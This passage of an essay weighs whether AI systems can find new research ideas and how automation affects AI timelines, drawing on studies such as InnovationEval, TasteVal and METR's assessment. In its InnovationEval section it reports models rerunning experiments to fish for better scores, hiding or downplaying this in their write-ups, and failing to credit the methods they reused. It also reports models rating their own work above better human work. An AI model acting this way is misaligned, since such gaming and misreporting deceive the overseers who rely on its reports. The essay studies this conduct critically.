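3. **Judges who do not know the score.** Specialists would read a technical description of the system and decide how much of their own expertise still applied, before learning how well it performed.
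4. **Results that would count against each side.** A sceptic might name a job that the existing recipe will not learn at any affordable scale. A defender might name an amount of computation after which continued failure at that job would be persuasive.

The comparison with more computation gives sensible answers for most of the changes that Gundlach's team studied. The better balance between model size and data, for example, had a gain of 3.7, far below the threshold of 100. The transformer is harder to classify because its estimated gain over the LSTM was about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. It would have counted as a refinement when it appeared and as a conceptual shift six years later. Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the parties would also have to agree on the scale of the test.

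Only the company that built a leading model can run most of these tests on it, and companies have little reason to publish how they built their models or pay for the comparison. For now, even well-designed criteria could not settle whether Astra contains a new idea.

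## Whether AI systems can find new research ideas

The third premise is that AI built by current methods cannot find the missing idea. People who disagree about what a paradigm is can still test this by giving AI systems research problems whose answers the systems have never seen. Sceptics expect the systems to fail because of how models learn. Pretraining teaches a model to continue existing work, so it starts with the concepts of the people who wrote that work. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers to questions developers chose. Neither stage rewards a model for noticing that researchers in a field are asking the wrong question.

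### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind asks whether an AI system with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, and concludes that current LLMs could not.

Zahavy relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain makes streets wet and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction infers that rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, such as a burst pipe to explain a wet street under a clear sky. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot perform the kind of abduction that produces new axioms. Einstein drew this step as a jump in a letter to a friend, because he saw no logical path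 from experience to the basic principles of a theory.

Induction could not have produced general relativity, Zahavy argues, because there was almost nothing wrong with the existing theory's predictions. Newton's physics has two kinds of mass. Inertial mass, m_i, is a body's resistance to acceleration, and gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body with acceleration a, where g is the strength of gravity,

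m_i a = m_g g

If inertial and gravitational mass are equal, everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory did not explain it, but a system trained to reduce prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. The one known exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy suspects that an AI looking for the most compact description of the data would also have proposed a planet, since that is a smaller addition than curved space.

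He rates LLMs much higher on deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions, and might even have noticed the conflict that motivated Einstein, between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the newer field theories of electromagnetism. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but abandoned them because of a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging gravitational fields. It took them two years to find the mistake. A program that systematically left out each assumption in turn might have found it sooner.

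Zahavy traces the jump to what Einstein called his happiest thought, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box would seem to fall, all at the same rate, just as they do on Earth. He concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating what the physicist would see and feel, which a model trained only on text cannot do. He proposes physically consistent world models in which an agent can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of an imagined lift. A video generator would not be enough, because it can show an apple falling just by copying what apples usually do in its training data.

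### How far the argument applies to AI research

Machine learning in 2026 is in a very different position from physics in 1907, because its failures are large and well known. For example, models still need around 200,000 times as much text as a child hears. An AI system trying to close this gap would have plenty of error to reduce, so if it failed, the reason would not be the lack of an error signal.

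The importance of bodily experience is also doubtful. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck did without it in 1900, when he explained the light that hot objects emit by assuming that energy comes in packets, which nobody can feel. They think AI systems instead lack a physical mechanism that penalizes errors heavily enough to force a change of mind, and they argue that a transformer running on fixed weights has no such mechanism at any size. However, companies do change the weights between versions, and failed experiments cost them money, so the objection applies better to a single conversation than to a whole research programme.

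Zahavy limits his remedy to the physical sciences and says that mathematics or computer science would need a simulation of something else. This is a major concession for the argument about automated research, because machine learning studies programs. Einstein had to imagine his box in empty space, but an AI agent can run a program, remove a layer or change the learning rule, and see what happens.

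He also accepts that Chollet's ARC puzzles require abduction, because they give too few examples to solve statistically, but thinks they lack physical manipulation. His paper appeared two months before ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to intervene in a small world to discover its rules. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score makes it hard to argue that LLMs cannot perform any abduction.

Other replies try to make the claim testable. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks a jump into four steps and tests the first two, which are giving up the usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then constructing the one answer that satisfies them. Several models can do both. But the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites the AI system Co-Scientist as counter-evidence.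 Its hypotheses led to predictions that laboratories later confirmed, although people selected the predictions to test.

One part of Zahavy's argument does apply to AI research. He notes that the work leading to general relativity became more complicated before it became simpler, and included years of wrong equations. An AI system that judges every step by its immediate result will tend to abandon such work early and patch the old theory instead. Several experiments from 2026 bear on this prediction about AI systems that do research.

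### InnovationEval and the hidden method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is the most direct test so far of whether AI can invent a machine learning method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round, in which two models had to improve on a strong existing method for training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the models' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had published in January 2026.

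In SDPO, a model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. The same model, given this feedback, then acts as teacher to the version without it. SDPO is closely related to the self-distillation method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used for continual learning, where the teacher is given a demonstration instead of feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been trained on the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI cut off their internet access so they could not look it up. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had to do the whole project itself, including coming up with ideas, writing the code, analysing the results and deciding what to try next.

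Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

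Both models wrote up their results as successes. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods at length but barely credited the existing work they drew on. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time it hoped to save.

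Two newer models took the same test after training on data that probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although the model had searched the provided code for that term. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result even with this help.

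Given these later runs, the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 in the first two runs measure execution and the choice of experiments as well as the ability to think of something new. A model that cannot get a good result from a published idea may also fail to get one from a good idea of its own, and then drop it.

### What one target method can establish

Most research projects do not succeed as SDPO did. Epoch AI did not report giving the same task to a group of human researchers, so nobody knows how often they would have matched SDPO. If, say, one serious attempt in fifty produced an improvement of that size, two AI systems exactly as good as human researchers would both fail about 96% of the time. A fairer comparison would need many hidden methods, several attempts at each, and human teams working under the same conditions.

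The low scores are still informative because the target was fairly modest. SDPO combines two established ideas, reinforcement learning and training one model to imitate another, so it counts as a new paradigm only in the weakest sense, a new training objective. The AI systems did not find such an objective in this case, even with a clear score and a large budget, though it seems like something they could find by trial and error. But a sceptic cannot use the result to show that AI will miss a new account of learning in particular, because the models also failed at something much more ordinary.

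### Projects without a score

Earlier systems could carry out a small research project from start to finish. *The AI Scientist* (2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a program that generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them. Its projects covered language models, diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step) and grokking (when a network suddenly starts to handle new examples long after it has memorised its training data). In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the program's successor to a workshop at a major machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

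This was mainly a test of execution. Workshops accept preliminary work, and peer review is an unreliable measure of quality even at the main conferences. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that two committees reviewing the same submissions to the NeurIPS conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. They add that developers can submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

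Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions, then asked each submission's authors to grade the paper the agent wrote. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each paper, with $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit.

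The agent did all the engineering, apart from one software bug that people had to fix. It searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the human authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did have ideas. Its first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, and the personas paper got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality.

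The agent's problems began when its first tests went badly. It tested its hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a result was negative. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, a conclusion one of the human authors called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agent that the papers were not good enough, it added caveats and narrowed its claims. It never started again from a different idea, although it finished each project with more than half of its model budget unspent.

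This behaviour fits Zahavy's prediction and Sutskever's view that a researcher needs a strong belief to know when to keep looking for a bug rather than give up on an idea. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to testing whether AI can reframe a question, because success required the agent to redesign the problem after its first approach failed. But Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was poor reasoning or a lack of creativity.

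The study included only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known as sceptics of runaway self-improvement. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although Sol spent money too quickly rather than too slowly, using the entire $3,000 in just over two days.

Unlike the models in InnovationEval, the agent reported its disappointing results honestly. It had no number to beat, which may be why it did not cheat. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later found. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to score research in training, and agents might learn when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected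 everything would have looked equally accurate.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a separate study, isolated the choice of experiments and found AI much stronger. In each project, the model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while another model, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

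Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard and measured how much computation each researcher needed to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Most recent progress has thus been in reaching good results faster rather than in far surpassing them.

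Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a language model sort 540 of the AI-designed submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjusted a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

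Sceptics can cite this finding, but the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A week of work on a well-defined task probably doesn't call for invention, so the study cannot show that humans have an ability that models lack. The labels are also uncertain, because researchers are still studying how well language models judge novelty. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing this.

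Newer models may be starting to make deeper changes. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than 1 modified submission in 30. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar change in a contest to train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable added new ideas to the best existing solution.

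Part of TasteVal bears on the claim that AI needs a score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that one existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The models could still work on the tasks without the score. They built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often used public datasets as likely matches for the hidden one. But a correct score existed and the models only had to guess it, which is easier than deciding what a field should value. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a benchmark closer to that, with 25 machine learning challenges in which agents devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

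Another result is relevant to Kuhn's point that only someone who knows what to expect can notice an anomaly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a crude guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by random variation. However, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance, while the best human experts measured this first. A researcher who skips that step can easily confuse anomalies with noise.

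Taste in the full sense includes deciding which problems are worth solving, and TasteVal does not measure that. Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work, published in November 2026, comes a little closer because the tasks arose in a real organisation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

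The staff-work test mainly measures execution and judgement, because its tasks did not require a new concept. But the models' preference for their own work could also hinder a conceptual shift. If AI systems did most of the reviewing in a field, they might give low marks to a better idea from elsewhere.

These studies indicate that the AI systems of 2026 handle execution well, choose experiments well when somebody has defined the goal, and do poorly when they have to rethink a failing project. They do not show that current methods cannot produce a system that does better, which is the stronger premise the sceptics' argument requires. Kirgis and colleagues used a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and if TasteVal's trend is right, results can become misleading within a few months.

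### Surprising proofs

The strongest evidence that AI systems can find new research ideas comes from mathematics. Since 1969, researchers have tried to find the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers grows with n. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps. Over decades, researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many experts expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier reported that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. Shortly before, an AI-generated algorithm had multiplied n-digit integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which specialists had widely believed was impossible.

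A system that only repeated the opinions in its training data would have tried to prove that the exponent was 2, so these proofs refute the simplest version of the argument from imitation. The same seems to be true outside mathematics. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the model with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

Yet the question about the exponent was already more than fifty years old, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. A proof checker also accepts a correct proof however strange it looks, so a surprising idea does not have to persuade anyone. Einstein's and Lavoisier's theories had to gain acceptance despite experts who judged them by older standards. Machine learning falls between these cases, because an experiment can show that a new method works, but people still have to decide that the experiment is worth running.

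The difference between answering questions and changing them is not sharp, though. In the 1830s Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations can be solved with a formula, a question others had long asked. To answer it, he developed the idea of a group, which became central to algebra and later to physics. An AI proof could likewise contain a concept that matters more than the theorem. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) accepts Zahavy's question about where new rules come from, but argues that none of Peirce's kinds of inference can explain new mathematical content by itself, and explores four possible routes.

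The best sign that an AI proof contains a new concept would be mathematicians using its ideas on other problems. The matrix multiplication proof is less than two weeks old, so it is too early to look for this. It would also help to know whether the model or a person first decided to look for an exponent above 2, since doubting the accepted answer was an important part of the discovery.

### Models with an early knowledge cutoff

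A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a past conceptual shift and see whether it could make that shift by itself. In early 2026 Hassabis proposed a version in which a model with a training cutoff of 1911 would try to come up with general relativity.

InnovationEval comes closest to a completed test of this kind, but its gap is months instead of years. InnovatorBench is an easier substitute. It removes the main innovation from the code behind 14 published papers and asks agents to supply the missing part, according to Papernotes' *InnovatorBench*. A model trained on one of the papers can do this from memory, so the method does not replace a real cutoff. Even a real cutoff does not protect a target for long, because later models can learn about it, as the newer models did with SDPO.

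Researchers can train a model on old text alone, but this limits its ability. In late 2025, a group centred on the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models trained from scratch on historical text, with the earliest cutoff at 1913. The group built them to study how people of the time thought, not to make discoveries. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens, roughly 1/300 of what a large modern model uses. If such a model failed to find general relativity, nobody could tell whether it lacked a mechanism for making conceptual jumps or had not learned enough.

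The recent history of AI would make a better subject, because much more text is available. To test whether a model could find a new architecture, researchers could give one with a training cutoff at the end of 2016 the task of improving machine translation, and see whether it came up with the transformer. To test whether a model could change a field's aims, they could use a cutoff of 2018, before the turn to scaling. They would give the model the literature on language processing and a budget, and ask what the field should work on next. It would pass if it proposed to stop designing a separate system for each task and spend the money on one much larger model.

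The test would need several precautions. The model should have to spend most of its budget on a single idea, because a list of ten thousand proposals would probably include the right one even if the model could not identify it. Judges should compare the model's choice with proposals that people made at the time, without knowing which came from the model. The people who design its reinforcement learning know what happened later, and could reveal the answer through the tasks they choose. The test should also include ideas that looked promising at the time but led to little, to check whether the model is just as likely to choose those.

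Repeated success with a 2018 cutoff would refute the third premise. Failure would be harder to interpret, because most human researchers in 2018 did not expect the turn to scaling either.

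## What each view implies for AI-accelerated timelines

How much time automated research saves depends on two quantities. One is W, the years of incremental work that human researchers still have to do. The other is P, the years they can expect to wait for a conceptual shift. If AI makes the incremental work s times as fast and the search for the new idea r times as fast, transformative AI arrives after

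T = W/s + P/r

years. Suppose that W is 5 and P is 10. Nobody knows the true values, so these numbers and everything calculated from them are only illustrative. Without help from AI, transformative AI takes 15 years. If AI makes the incremental work ten times as fast but does nothing for the search, it takes 10.5 years. If AI also doubles the speed of the search, it takes 5.5.

Speeding up the incremental work a thousandfold instead of tenfold would save less than six more months. Doubling the speed of the search would save five years, as much as making all the incremental work instantaneous. The fourth premise, that automated research saves little time, therefore holds only if P is large compared with W and r stays close to 1.

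AI can raise r without generating any ideas itself. Suppose people would spend half of the ten years thinking of candidate ideas and the other half testing them. If AI makes the tests ten times as fast, the search takes 5.5 years, so r is about 1.8. This only helps if people would eventually think of the right idea and try it.

### A wait of unknown length

An average wait of ten years does not rule out a shift next year. If a shift is equally likely in every month, the chance that one happens within t years is

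1 − e^(−rt/P)

With P = 10 and no help from AI, the chance of a shift within three years is 26%. If AI doubles the rate, it is 45%. The table shows what happens when five years of incremental work, at human speed, follow the shift:

| Help from AI | Average time | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 0% | 39% |
| s = 10, r = 1 | 10.5 years | 36% | 61% |
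| s = 10, r = 2 | 5.5 years | 59% | 85% |

In the second row, AI does not help with the search, but the chance of transformative AI within five years still rises from zero to 36%, because an idea found early by luck no longer needs five years of development. Automation can therefore greatly affect the earliest plausible dates even when it changes the average by less than a third.

Uncertainty about P also makes an early shift more likely. Suppose the average wait is either 2 years or 18, with equal probability. The overall average is still 10 years, but the chance of a shift within 3 years rises to 47%.

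A constant chance also means that years of failed search don't shorten the expected wait, which is still ten years after nine without success. A constant chance might suit an idea that depends on one person's unusual thought. But if normal science brings revolutions closer by exposing anomalies, as Kuhn believed, the chance should rise with the amount of normal science done, and a large s would also increase r.

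Companies can do some of the incremental work before the idea arrives, such as building data centres, collecting data and improving their software. If all the work could run in parallel with the search, T would be the longer of W/s and P/r. With a fixed wait of ten years, a tenfold speed-up of the incremental work would then save no time. With a random wait, it would cut the average T from 11.1 years to 10.0, because without the speed-up the idea would sometimes arrive before the other work was finished. Doubling the speed of the search would still save about five more years.

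Current methods and a new idea could also be alternative routes. Suppose that current methods could reach transformative AI, but only after forty years of improvements at human speed. A new idea expected in ten years would make that route irrelevant. But if AI made the improvements ten times as fast, they would take four years and would probably get there first. The premise that current methods stall therefore has to mean that no realistic amount of incremental work would be enough, because if they are merely slow, a large s can make them the faster route.

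### Values for each view

If LeCun is right about world models, people have already found the main idea, so P is zero and the remaining work is mostly normal science. Robots limit how much AI can speed up that work, since a robot arm takes just as long to lift a cup however fast its software runs. If half of the five years of incremental work were physical trials that AI could not speed up, the total would fall to 2.75 years instead of six months.

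Money can partly relax this limit. The 15,022 hours of robot video behind RoboJEPA would take one robot 1.7 years of continuous recording, but a hundred robots could do it in about a week. Variety is harder to buy, because someone has to put the robots in different places, reset the objects and repair what breaks. Adding factories also doesn't make a three-day chemical process finish sooner. LeCun's view thus implies slower progress than if software were the only limit, but it gives no reason to expect a long search for a new idea.

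Chollet still expected a shift, but the pace of progress has exceeded his expectations twice. The formula can represent this either by halving P to five years or by leaving P at ten and doubling r, and both give a total of 5.5 years. Halving P means the missing idea was closer than he thought, while doubling r means AI helped people reach it sooner. His own test cannot distinguish these explanations, since Astra's score would look the same under both.

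A third possibility is that ordinary training gave Astra the kind of abstraction that Chollet thought was missing. In that case, some of the work he thought required a new idea was actually incremental. A forecaster who made this mistake would have applied r to work that AI speeds up by s, and so would have greatly underestimated how much automation would help.

Sutskever's view leaves r the most uncertain. If decisive experiments need as little compute as he says, AI systems could try thousands of ideas at once, and a shortage of chips would not hold up the search. But if the field mainly lacks ideas, as he also thinks, quick tests would mostly help rule out bad ideas faster. They might also lead researchers to drop a good idea whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with scale.

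Sutskever's point about diminishing returns from similar researchers also affects r, the factor by which AI speeds up the search for ideas. Suppose ten groups of AI systems are each as good at finding ideas as all human researchers together. If the groups think independently of people and of one another, r is 11. If they all have the same ideas because companies trained them on the same data, r is at most 2. If Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years leaves out help from AI, r = 2 would shorten it to 2.5 to 10 years.

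If current methods are enough, P is zero and the whole timeline depends on s. Five years of work would take two and a half years at s = 2 and six months at s = 10. Hassabis, who expects one or two more breakthroughs, falls in between. Two breakthroughs would add four years if each took two years on average and AI did not help find them. Karpathy's decade of repairs corresponds to W = 10 and P = 0, so it shrinks faster than Sutskever's wait as s rises.

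### Byrnes and a fast finish

Even if a new paradigm takes a long time to find, AI could transform the world quickly afterwards. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, but that a new paradigm could get there within two years of first seeming relevant. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

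Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome, and it had little time to evolve after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which was obviously connected to life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning method that current AI does not use.

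He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computation companies used for LLMs in 2022. He estimates that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for automated AI research in which, by his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

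The difference comes from imitation. LLMs became useful early by learning from human text, but Byrnes thinks this source of ability has a natural ceiling. A system that learns without imitation has to reach human understanding by itself, much as AlphaZero had to learn chess. He argues that any obstacle that could keep such a system from superintelligence would probably also have stopped it before it became useful. Once it was useful, developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it. They could also borrow tricks from about 100,000 neuroscience papers, once they understood how the brain's parts fit together.

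Byrnes tentatively expects the new paradigm in 5 to 25 years. With P = 15, the middle of his range, and W = 2, the most he allows for the final stage, the total is 17 years without AI. A tenfold speed-up of the incremental work would save less than two years. Any further saving depends on r, and Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search only as other research tools have, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch. His argument is therefore the clearest case for the fourth premise, even though he expects the final stage to be extremely fast.

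Byrnes's comparison of AI with Google now seems to understate how much AI can help research. His example of a valuable idea that stayed undiscovered for a long time was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The result is weaker evidence about the search Byrnes has in mind, because the conjecture came with an agreed standard of proof.

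A comment on the essay disputes the fast finish. The commenter expects weaker versions of a new paradigm to come first. Before anyone makes these versions efficient, developers would combine them with LLMs, train them on human text and run them on large clusters. The commenter thinks such a system would automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. They add that LLMs took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern one. They also estimate that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best players.

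Seven years passed between the 2017 transformer paper and the first reasoning model, which supports the commenter's view. But much of that time went into building data centres and training specialists that a new paradigm could also use. Byrnes is probably right that the next idea would spread faster than the last, though two years is a bold upper limit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation,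 staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

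When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to public tests less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure would be weak evidence of the company's own acceleration.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the released models alone could still fit a single sudden jump, at Mythos, with otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. The estimate also surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

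In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

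Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

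METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if progress reaches twice its earlier pace, or the company expects it to, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

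### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which seems to conflict with progress only doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how both could be true. Models improve through better methods and more training computation, and AI research speeds up only the methods. For total progress to double, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds of normal progress, or three times as fast if they supply half.

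Researchers also need computation to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter equally, and that progress in methods is proportional to

√(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation stays the same, labour then has to become four times as productive to double the rate at which methods improve, and nine times as productive to triple it. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that labour must speed up by a factor of about four to nine to double overall progress. Researchers need more labour to keep the same pace as they use up the easier ideas, so her rough estimate for autumn 2026 rises to ten.

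In the timeline formula, s is how much faster progress becomes, so it is about 2. Using the productivity figure of 10 would overstate the time saved. With s = 2, W = 5 and P = 10, the total falls from 15 years to 12.5. If current methods are enough, it falls from 5 years to 2.5.

Cotra stresses that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. If s started at 2 and doubled every year, five years of incremental work would take about a year and a half. But growth in s would not shorten a ten-year wait unless r rose too. The square-root formula could also overestimate the speedup. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computation and researchers already use all the computation they have, more labour would not allow more experiments, though it could still help people choose better ones.

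METR's estimate is mainly evidence about s, because its public part tracks scores on well-specified tasks. Nothing in the public evidence points to a conceptual shift inside Anthropic, though one could have raised the same scores and outsiders might not know. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms, which could be many refinements rather than a conceptual shift.

Measuring r directly would take far longer. If conceptual shifts come once in ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is 74%, or 55% if AI has doubled the rate. Three years without a shift would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI helps the search. Tests of whether AI systems can find new ideas provide earlier but indirect evidence.

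### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how they divide their computation, and how well people oversee AI agents. According to Anthropic's figures for the first of these, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

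The categories come from a scale Epoch AI proposed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

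Moderate bias in the ratings is unlikely to explain all of a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The exact figure is less certain because Claude graded work it had helped produce. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, so people should independently check a sample of the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly while people did the rest one task after another at the old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's work takes time, but Claude also helps with much of the remaining 74%, so the actual speed-up could be lower or higher. The index is best read as evidence of what makes s rise, while METR's estimate comes closer to measuring s.

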